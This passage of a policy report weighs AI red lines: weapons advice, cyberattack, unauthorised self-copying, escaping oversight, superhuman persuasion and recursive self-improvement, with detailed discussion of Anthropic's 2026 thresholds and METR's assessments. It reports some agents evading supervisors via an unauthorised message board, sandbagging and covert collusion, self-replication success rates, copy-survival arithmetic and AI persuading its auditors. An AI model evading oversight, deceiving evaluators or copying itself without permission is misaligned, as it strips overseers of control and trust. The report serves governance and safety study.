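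Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). These results don't rule out that AI helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A regulator who had set the capability threshold at a doubling of the chance of success couldn't tell from this trial whether the models had reached it.

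AI helped much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This result is consistent with the laboratory trial if AI supplies knowledge more readily than manual skill. Participants in both arms of that trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. But the models also made plain mistakes, such as recommending the wrong DNA sequences. Zhang also found that the models working alone often beat the novices using them, so a trial with untrained users can understate what a model can contribute.

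According to the unofficial notes, Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, and Anthropic has since treated Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. On novel weapons, Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models had not reached CB-2. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's report on both models, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

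That last admission sounds close to a crossing of the CB-2 threshold, but whether it is one depends on Anthropic's definition. The definition used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The current version, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but read literally, the new wording could exclude a model that makes a strong team much stronger without replacing its best member.

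Outsiders would also find the judgment hard to check. Anthropic later decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says the company depends on evaluations that take a lot of human labour. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

Weapons advice easily meets the severity criterion, and the laboratory trial shows that researchers can study it without endangering anyone. The ability is only partly separable, because a model that could replace a leading weapons specialist would probably also be very good at developing vaccines. Abstaining from CB-2 would therefore probably mean giving up that help with vaccines. A red line would come too late to prevent the creation of CB-1 models, but Anthropic judges that CB-2 models do not yet exist.

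The most serious objection to listing this capability is that a lack of knowledge may not be what stops attackers. If the obstacles are materials, equipment and practice, restricting AI gives up medical research and prevents few attacks. The trial gives this some support, but it tested amateurs using models now more than a year old, and CB-2 concerns well-funded teams that already have laboratories. The objection is therefore stronger against a strict rule for CB-1 than against one for CB-2. Relying on models to refuse requests is a doubtful alternative to a ban, since 89.6 per cent of Zhang's participants reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the safeguards.

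A drafter would at least have an existing norm to work from, because treaties already cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Several Athens participants wanted to extend those treaties to AI through court rulings because they feared a new treaty would be weaker. According to the *Global Call*, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has begun a list of possible misuses of AI in its field.

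### Attacking critical computer systems

The Beijing statement sets its red line at systems that can, on their own, carry out cyberattacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", but it gives no figure. The *Global Call* would stop the uncontrolled release of agents with any of several abilities, including finding and exploiting flaws faster than defenders can repair them, helping novices trick large numbers of people out of their passwords, and attacking well-defended infrastructure from the first intrusion to the final damage without human help. The Athens participants named automated attacks as an unacceptable risk. But the red lines they discussed under that heading were about secret messages between AI systems and access to sensitive data, so a highly skilled attacker that communicated openly could comply with them.

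The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 probably had the ability that the Beijing scientists wanted no system to have, though this depends on how large a loss counts as serious. A rule that restricted only the release of AI systems would not have covered these agents.

OpenAI's September rating of Astra as Critical is stronger evidence about ability, because the company defines that level by what a model can do against well-protected systems in general. The rating is OpenAI's own, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to restrict its product. The ability isn't confined to OpenAI. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the earlier Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing programs that exploit software flaws, though only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview.

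Cyberattack is almost the reverse of weapons advice on these criteria. Evaluators can measure it fairly well, since an attack on a practice network either succeeds or fails. But the experiment itself is dangerous, and in 2026 two companies' tests reached real organisations. The harm can be very large, though people can repair much of it by restoring data and replacing machines, whereas they can't recall a released pathogen. An attack that shut down hospitals or power stations for long enough would kill people, so a drafter could still call the worst cases irreversible.

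Separability and cost count most heavily against listing the general skill, because defenders and ordinary programmers need it too. If one attacker already has such a system and a ban stops every law-abiding company from building another, the attacker can search the world's software for flaws while defenders lack the best tool for finding them first. This objection grows stronger as more systems acquire the ability, and by the autumn of 2026 it was strong enough to outweigh the case for a ban on creating systems at Astra's level.

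A drafter can still write narrower rules that leave defensive work mostly intact. These could forbid giving anonymous users unrestricted access to the most capable agents, and forbid laboratories from testing those agents on machines that can reach the outside world, because defenders don't need either practice.

### Copying itself without permission

Self-copying looks like the easiest of the five to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts it with power-seeking and argues that copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes. The Beijing statement includes both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so it also covers self-improvement.

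Researchers who have tried to test for self-copying disagree about what counts. *SOCK*, a benchmark for language models (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), requires a model to be able to keep copies of itself running and make them on different kinds of computer, not just make one that works. It grades replication and persistence separately.

Persistence matters because a system that copies itself spreads only if enough of its copies survive. Suppose that every copy makes two more each day and that defenders then find and delete a fraction *d* of all copies. The number of copies is multiplied by 3(1 − *d*) each day, so it grows only if defenders miss more than a third of them. If they find 90 per cent, a thousand copies fall to less than one within six days. If they find 50 per cent, a single copy becomes about 190,000 in a month, provided that there are enough computers to run them.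 The system is equally good at copying itself in both cases, but its copies survive at different rates, which depend on the defenders as much as on the system.

Other tests look at propensity. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), agents manage a cluster of machines like those that run commercial websites, with ordinary goals such as spreading the workload or keeping a service available. The evaluators follow an agent through analysing its goal, deciding to replicate, making a working copy and checking that this solved the problem. The tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) are similar. The agent isn't asked to copy anything, so it has to notice a problem, such as a sustained heavy load, and choose to replicate.

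These tests also show that the definition depends on permission, which no measure of skill can detect. Adding copies of a busy service is often what a good engineer would do, and an agent that does so is in breach only if its instructions didn't permit it. The OECD article suggests drawing such a boundary by first settling which cases are clearly acceptable and which clearly are not, then using further examples to narrow the grey area. Restarting a service on request would be acceptable, but an agent installing itself on rented machines that nobody approved would not. An agent with a general instruction to keep a website running falls somewhere in between until its operator states how many copies it may make and where.

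AI models' success rate in the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests reportedly rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. Success in these controlled settings doesn't show that a model could steal its own files, pay for computers and avoid discovery in the outside world. According to the *Global Call*, forecasters whom Google DeepMind consulted in 2024 thought AI might be able to spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. Models therefore already have the component skills, but they may not be able to keep themselves running reliably outside a test.

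These skills are hard to remove because they are the ordinary skills of running computers. A developer can much more easily restrict what a model has access to. The Athens participants proposed that advanced models should have no direct access to the hardware they run on and no dealings with large financial or cloud computing services. Some of them doubted that these restrictions would hold, because a capable model might find a back door or persuade a person to help. Even so, little would be lost by imposing them, since hardly any customer needs a system that copies itself without asking.

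Unauthorised copying can turn a harm that people could stop into one they can't, because switching off the original system no longer ends it. Copying arguably harms nobody by itself, since any serious danger comes from what the program could already do before it spread. It is still a good candidate for a list if the entry specifies copies that survive outside their developer's control, because a ban on every system able to copy software would cover most programming assistants.

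### Escaping human oversight

Escape from oversight is the most serious of the five dangers and the hardest to define. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* applies the term "loss of control" to systems that people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, systems that resist or get round human oversight, and systems that recursively improve themselves. The term therefore covers a fault in the system, a failure of the people in charge and a method of research, and a test for one would not detect the others.

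Narrower definitions also have problems. The Beijing statement forbids a system to "unduly increase its power and influence". According to the OECD article, it is unclear whether this covers a persuasive answer, or a request for more computing power to finish a job the user wanted done. The article's more exact wording covers actions that leave the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. But that might include saving a file or learning a user's preferences, so the drafter would still need to list permitted cases.

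The *Global Call* would ban developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately once they have lost meaningful control. Whether people can shut a system down depends as much on how it is distributed and run as on the system itself. If a million people have downloaded a model, nobody can switch off every copy, even if each one would shut down on command. Taken literally, this red line would forbid developers to publish any powerful model for download. Some drafters may want that, in which case they should state it explicitly.

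The last of the five Beijing red lines, on deception, helps enforce the other four. A system crosses it by consistently causing its designers or regulators to misjudge whether it would or could cross the others. No ordinary test can confirm this, because a system that testers catch has not misled them consistently. Testers could instead measure the ability to deceive indirectly. One team could train models to conceal a harmless skill, and a second team that knew nothing about the skill could try to find it. If the second team missed the skill in eight of 20 models, regulators would know roughly how much to trust a test that finds nothing, at least when people have trained the model to conceal the skill.

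Current systems show parts of this capability. The agents that coordinated through an unauthorised message board in July were getting round their supervisors, whatever their reasons. The Athens experts also treated deliberate underperformance in tests and covert collusion as already observed in advanced systems. None of this amounts to permanent escape. Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low, partly because the model was no more capable than Fable 5, which had received the same rating, and partly because it showed no new worrying tendencies. The reasoning is sensible for one step, but the Opus 5 rating can be only as good as the Fable 5 rating. The 2026 breaches involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic assessed alongside Fable 5, resulted from misconfigured tests, so they don't refute the rating. They do show that people can lose control of a situation even when the model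 has no plan to escape.

The case against listing escape from oversight is that a rule has little practical force if nobody can check compliance. IDAIS would require developers to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines. The OECD article says developers of current language models probably cannot do this. If both are right, listing this capability would prohibit many systems that people use every day. The article accepts this and compares AI with nuclear power, where an operator has to prove that a plant is safe enough even if nobody yet knows how to build one that is.

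That comparison is persuasive for systems that could do irreversible harm, but much less so for a chatbot that drafts letters. Whoever writes the list can respond by limiting the entry to agents that plan over long periods and have enough resources to do great damage, which is close to what Cohen and his co-authors proposed. The entry would then meet the criteria of severity and danger in the experiment, and it would be defined by features of training that a regulator can inspect instead of an ability that nobody can measure directly. Abstaining would mean giving up agents that can plan, which companies want. Nobody wants the agents to escape, but developers have not shown that they can provide the planning without that risk.

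Governments and companies have so far agreed to less than a red line. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers committed under the Paris call of November 2026 to providing ways to interrupt their models, and evaluations should cover loss of control. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

### Superhuman persuasion

Persuasion is the capability with the clearest evidence that AI has overtaken human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that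 of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people by 7.2, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. After 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, they reached 9.7, still clearly below the AI. No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

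A fourth experiment involved real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or a professional from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional increased it by about 7 pence.

AI won largely by saying more. It wrote 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When AI had to write at human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt lied to had almost no connection with the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong.

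Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared when they asked again after about four and a half months. Their participants were paid volunteers who agreed to have a long conversation with a stranger, so a campaign that sent unsolicited messages would probably achieve less.

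Superhuman persuasion is easy to measure and safe to test, but it fares badly on the remaining criteria. A single conversation does no irreversible harm. The tested systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the Athens proposal to bar systems with superhuman persuasion from public release would arguably have applied to assistants that people were already using. A developer could, in a sense, separate the ability from useful ones by slowing the system down. But few people would want an assistant that took a minute and a half to write three sentences, and those who rely on AI for information would lose the most.

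The threshold may also be in the wrong place. Holding 14-minute conversations with a million voters would take debaters about 233,000 hours and cost a campaign £7 million at the £30 an hour that the debaters earned. An AI system only as good as a debater could hold the same conversations far more cheaply and all at once. Much of the danger to elections therefore comes from scale, and a system wouldn't need to be superhuman to cause it.

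Those who want persuasion on the list can reply that small effects matter in close elections and that people may talk to an AI system every day. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that a system with aims of its own could persuade the people who audit it. Even though the effect fades, it might last long enough for them to decide to release the system. This is a good reason to keep auditors from relying on conversation with the system they are auditing, but it doesn't justify banning every persuasive assistant.

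A red line on manipulation is better defined by how a system is used than by how persuasive it is. The *Global Call* entry already applies only when someone uses a system to manipulate large populations. The Athens participants singled out hidden loyalty, where a system secretly serves its provider or deployer instead of the person it is talking to. A law against covert mass campaigns and secret loyalties would cover even a mediocre persuader, but it would not restrict an honest system for being very convincing.

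### What a ban on creation could still prevent

The verdicts differ enough between known and novel weapons for each to need its own row.

| Capability | Severe and irreversible | Danger in the experiment | Measurable | Early enough to prevent creation | Separable | Cost of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Low, with harmless substitutes | Partly | No | Partly | Moderate |
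| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Low, with harmless substitutes | Partly | Probably | Partly | High |
| Attacking critical computer systems | Severe, often repairable | High | Fairly well | No | Hardly | High |
| Copying itself without permission | Can make other harms irreversible | High if containment fails | Fairly well | Only for survival in the wild | Access yes, skill no | Low |
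| Escaping human oversight | Yes | High | Poorly | Only for lasting escape | Not yet | High |
| Superhuman persuasion | Mostly fades | Low | Well | No | Only by slowing the system | High |

A law against creating AI capabilities in known weapons, cyberattack or persuasion would come too late. Developers could delete the models they still control, at great expense, but not the copies that others have downloaded or stolen, and they would still know how to build more. Governments can still restrict who uses these systems and what the systems connect to, and require companies to store them securely.

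That leaves three entries for which preventing creation makes sense: systems that could replace leading specialists in developing a novel weapon, systems whose copies could survive outside anyone's control, and long-term planning agents that people could not reliably stop. Current systems already have some of the skills each would need, so a developer might cross the line by improving an existing model, without starting a new project. Anthropic's growing doubt about CB-2 suggests this may happen soon for novel weapons. If drafters wait for a clear finding, the model may already exist by the time they get one.

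## Self-improving AI as a worked entry

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing better AI systems, which then design better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The idea remained speculation for half a century. By 2026, several start-ups were openly pursuing it, as the game theorist Vincent Conitzer describes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), and the largest AI companies were discussing it as a near-term possibility.

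The Beijing red line on self-copying also covers systems that can improve themselves without human approval and assistance. The Athens participants wanted to stop systems from rewriting themselves while running. Self-improvement is hard to define as an entry because companies already use AI to build AI, so a drafter has to separate the kind worth forbidding from ordinary development work.

### Why list it

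One argument is that AI could improve itself faster than people can check it. Suppose a company needs twelve months to build a model and two months to test it, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The second model takes six months, the third takes three and the fourth takes six weeks, which is less time than the tests. If the company never waits for test results, every model after the first arrives within a year of it, however many there are. Real development would not speed up so regularly, because training a large model takes some minimum amount of time. But Rodriguez worries about the same trend in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, pointing out that each round leaves less time to verify a model before it helps to build its successor.

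Requiring a person to approve each step may not help much. Conitzer compares the approver to a bail judge who sees that a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, engineers will find it hard to overrule a superhuman system that recommends an even more capable one.

The other argument is that nobody may be able to reverse the experiment. Conitzer distinguishes three outcomes if the process takes off. The mildest is a much stronger version of today's AI that still acts mostly through computers. In the second, AI runs factories and robots but reasons in ways that people can follow. In the third and most extreme, it thinks in concepts that people can't grasp, and consulting them would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. A company might recover from the first outcome by switching systems off and repairing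 the damage, but in the third, people might not understand what had gone wrong. Conitzer doesn't say which outcome is most likely, and he doubts that many people have thought about it carefully.

Some researchers hope to have AI do the safety research as well, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. Conitzer thinks some help of this kind is sensible. But if people hand all safety research over to AI, their last safety work is building the system that will do it, and they have to get that system right without knowing which of the three outcomes to prepare for.

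### Why not list it

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a scientist at a leading AI company who objects to the idea that self-improvement is absent today and will arrive when somebody gets it working. The scientist expects something much more gradual. Programmers have long used software to improve software, and there is no obvious point at which that becomes an AI system improving AI.

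In a small experiment that supports this, Conitzer asked a commercial AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements it tried several, apparently with some success. The model was poor because he had so little computing power. A literal ban on AI that builds AI would forbid this harmless exercise. It would also shut down much of the industry, since Claude now writes over 90 per cent of its own code, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, as cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

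The work could also speed up research and bring better medicines and safety tools sooner. One scientist interviewed by Field and colleagues warned that a fixed threshold might turn out to be "not that big of a deal" once a company reached it. Two Anthropic staff members quoted by Conitzer add that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, so for most people change would still come slowly. This is reassuring about the danger, but it also weakens the case for hurrying, because if hospitals and drug trials will delay the benefits anyway, a pause in the laboratory sacrifices less than it seems to.

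### Definitions and their arithmetic

This entry depends on how self-improving AI is defined. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, uses a strict definition, under which an AI system must design and develop its own successor without any human intervention. This is clear, but a company could avoid ever meeting the definition by keeping one person in the process with a trivial task, such as pressing a button.

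OpenAI and Anthropic have instead defined their thresholds by the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that produces a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

Anthropic's former AI R&D-5 threshold was two years of average progress in one year. The company measured progress in effective computing power, which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware, and estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth at that rate is 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

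A fivefold pace looks far more demanding than a twofold one, and over a full year it is, since 35 multiplied by itself five times is more than 50 million. But OpenAI's wording requires only several months. Three months at five times the normal pace yield 1.25 years of progress, and nine months at the normal pace add another 0.75, which makes two years in all. If three months count as "several", a short burst could therefore cross both lines, while a steady doubling would cross Anthropic's and never come near OpenAI's. (This assumes that both companies start from the same normal pace, although their baselines differ.)

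Anthropic has since changed its wording. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. For the line to be crossed, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power. The new baseline makes it harder for critics to show that a company has crossed the line, because the fastest rate is higher than the average used before. If the average was 35-fold a year and the fastest sustained rate was 50-fold, the line would move from about 1,200-fold in a year to 2,500-fold.

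### What happened at Anthropic in 2026

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the company used its own models to produce the ratings. The figure also doesn't measure the pace of research, since a company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and progress no faster if the remaining three-quarters limited the overall pace.

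Anthropic's public risk report in August described a considerable speed-up in pace from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below a factor of two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February case on this risk didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey with a small sample provided little evidence. In November, METR reviewed the August document in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

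The fullest evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the evaluators spent eleven weeks with internal data and staff. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks. The 1.9 estimate is fragile, because other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

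Outsiders can't examine the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted most of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He may be right, in which case the best proof that somebody has crossed the line may also show others how to cross it.

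METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Eighty per cent of the 0.9 increase in pace is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. A rule that requires AI to double the pace by itself would therefore not yet apply, but the total increase would nearly meet a rule that requires a doubling with AI as a plausible main cause.

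Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it published an assessment of its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, which it judged not to have met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the next day the company told investors it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Both judgements can be correct because the first concerns a single model and the second is a forecast. If the rule had covered only what the company had observed, Anthropic could have kept reporting that it had not crossed the threshold.

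A definition based on staff productivity would have triggered an alarm earlier. Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress, which comes from better methods and more computing power. If the two normally contribute equally and computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up.

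Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives these equal weight, output grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the labour requirement to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would be without AI.

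The agreement between these two figures is weak evidence, since METR's earlier research found that people answer such surveys unreliably. Kwa (2026) makes a separate estimate from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He infers that this more than doubled each researcher's output, but says that colleagues at METR disagree with him.

The table applies each definition to Anthropic in November 2026.

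| Definition | Has Anthropic crossed it? |
|---|---|
| AI builds its successor without people | No; METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself |
| AI is able to improve itself without human approval and assistance (Beijing) | Arguable, since a system can carry out many of the steps but people still direct the process |
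| A generation's progress in one-fifth of the 2024 time (OpenAI) | Not on METR's figures, whose highest estimate is about three times the earlier pace |
| Two years of average progress in one (Anthropic, formerly) | About at the line, if benchmark scores are a fair substitute for effective computing power |
| Twice the fastest earlier pace, observed or expected (Anthropic, now) | Yes, by the company's own forecast |
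| AI leads a fixed share of research | Yes if the limit is a quarter, no if it is half |

### What AI researchers think of such a line

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, after inviting 182. They found seven of the 25 through published work on self-improvement, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Eighteen saw it as a risk that magnifies others, because a system that speeds up research also makes every other dangerous ability arrive sooner.

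They nevertheless split over red lines, and even supporters saw problems. The most fundamental complaint was that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it matches the danger. The definitions above support this, since the rise in benchmark scores can be measured but the scores themselves are not what people fear. Participants also disagreed about timing. One said that a line drawn too early would handicap useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This describes their appeal fairly, because a crude rule is harder for a company to argue its way out of. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how much research AI is doing.

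The interviews also suggest that the rule should apply before release. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. METR's findings fit that expectation. The models behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased, so a rule that began at release would not have covered them.

The interviews support only limited conclusions. Only 14 per cent of those invited took part, and people who find the subject important were probably more willing to accept. A single researcher developed the categories for sorting the answers, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts, including the one on red lines. The interviews also took place before the following year's acceleration, which might have shifted participants' views in either direction.

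### A game between two developers

A developer that considers self-improvement dangerous may still start it because a rival will. At an event in October 2026, Conitzer heard people describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. He built a simple model to test this description.

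Two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a party a benefit of 1, but a single start also causes expected damage *r* to both parties. In one version the damage adds up, so two starts cause 2*r*. In the other, two starts are no more dangerous than one, which would be true if the process either always ended in disaster or never did. The table gives one party's payoff.

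| Damage | Both start | It starts alone | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4, adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/4, adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, does not add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When damage adds up, starting changes a party's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the rival does. Each party therefore starts if *r* is below 1. If *r* is below 1/2, both gain from this, as in the first row. If *r* is between 1/2 and 1, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, as in the second row, and only a rule that binds both will stop them. If *r* is above 1, starting lowers a party's own payoff, so it should abstain even without a treaty.

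In the last row, by contrast, each party does best by matching its rival. If the rival abstains, a party should abstain, because 0 is better than −1/2. If the rival starts, it should start too, because the damage will happen anyway and −1/2 is better than −3/2. Both abstaining and both starting are therefore stable. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, but Conitzer offers a more fitting story. Two neighbours who like candles share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights a candle and the house burns down, the other loses nothing further by having lit one too. Yet it would be absurd for both to light candles when both could leave them unlit. Conitzer suggests they might do so out of habit, if candles used to be small and harmless. AI companies, he suggests, may likewise be carrying on from a time when the stakes were lower.

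The truth probably lies between the two versions. If a second start adds half as much damage as the first, the same comparisons give a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1 and a Stag Hunt when it is between 1 and 2. Above 2, each party should abstain whatever the other does. A red line therefore needs less enforcement the worse people believe the danger to be, because each party wants to cheat in a Prisoner's Dilemma, while in a Stag Hunt each needs only good reason to believe that the other is abstaining.

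That conclusion depends on both parties agreeing on how great the danger is. Suppose that damage does not add up, and that one party believes *r* is 1/4 while the other believes it is 3/2. The optimist will start whatever the other party does. The pessimist, knowing this, does best by starting too, although it expects to end up worse off. Conitzer's model also treats the decision as pressing a button, when in practice work turns gradually into self-improvement. He notes that people could make the decision sharp by defining a red line. A clear definition would help even if the line's exact position were somewhat arbitrary, because neither party can hold back at a point they haven't agreed on.

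### The demand for a limit

On 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect, The Future Society and the French centre CeSIA issued the *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026), which asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". It proposes that they use the companies' own thresholds to set a common one that independent bodies can verify. It also asks for an authority with power over systems used inside companies, real access for outside auditors, and arrangements for handling a crisis, including ways to shut systems down. Twenty-two organisations had signed within four days. Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had already asked for a limit, and on 28 September Brakel (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, repeated that request in *We must pressure AI companies*.

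The statement describes a ban until safety is shown, and Conitzer's account of the October event suggests that experts are far from agreeing on what would show it. The organisers asked his working group for concrete, achievable conditions under which self-improvement should go ahead. One person couldn't imagine any reasonable list and left. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing computer security weaknesses to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions differed so widely because the participants were imagining different outcomes.

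No government seems to have adopted the proposed limit by early December. Companies' statements have gone further than their binding commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that companies should pursue self-improvement very carefully, "if at all". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He said it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable. He asked Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside the company can confirm the original schedule or the delay.

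The 14-day wait is also a mild restriction. Staff can presumably keep using the previous model during the wait, so the company loses only two weeks of the new model's extra help. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow time for serious testing between generations but would still permit self-improvement at a slower pace.

### Writing the entry

A drafter can't sensibly forbid the ability to do AI research, because it is nearly the same as the ability to write good software. But developers can choose how much of the process to hand over to AI. The entry could forbid them from letting an AI system design and train a more capable successor unless people who understand the design and are free to reject it have approved it first. AI could still write code, run experiments and train toy models like Conitzer's, but a company could not reduce its staff's role to buying hardware and signing forms. The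 weak point is the word "understand", because an approver who relies on the system's own explanation is in the same position as the judge with the risk score.

For that reason the entry also needs a limit on pace, which should take effect while people can still follow the work. A government might need a year to respond, and in that time developers would make two years of progress at twice the normal pace, or five years at five times the pace. This favours Anthropic's limit over OpenAI's. Estimates for 2026 range from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so the rule should apply unless a developer can show that it is below the limit.

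A twofold limit with that burden of proof would have halted some of Anthropic's work in November 2026. A threefold limit would be less drastic but give less warning. Under either limit, work could resume once specified safeguards were in place, such as completed outside tests of the current model and protection against theft. The ban on handing over the whole process would have to last longer, until researchers could at least say which of Conitzer's three outcomes they expected and why.

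## Turning a list into rules that can be checked and revised

If governments agreed to forbid AI systems whose copies could survive outside anyone's control, developers would still not know which experiments to cancel, and inspectors would not know what to look for. To turn this red line into a rule, drafters have to name the forbidden step, choose something measurable to stand in for the capability, and set the limit low enough to leave time for a response. They also have to specify who decides whether a system has reached the limit, what happens when it does, and how entries can be added to or removed from the list.

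### Setting the margin

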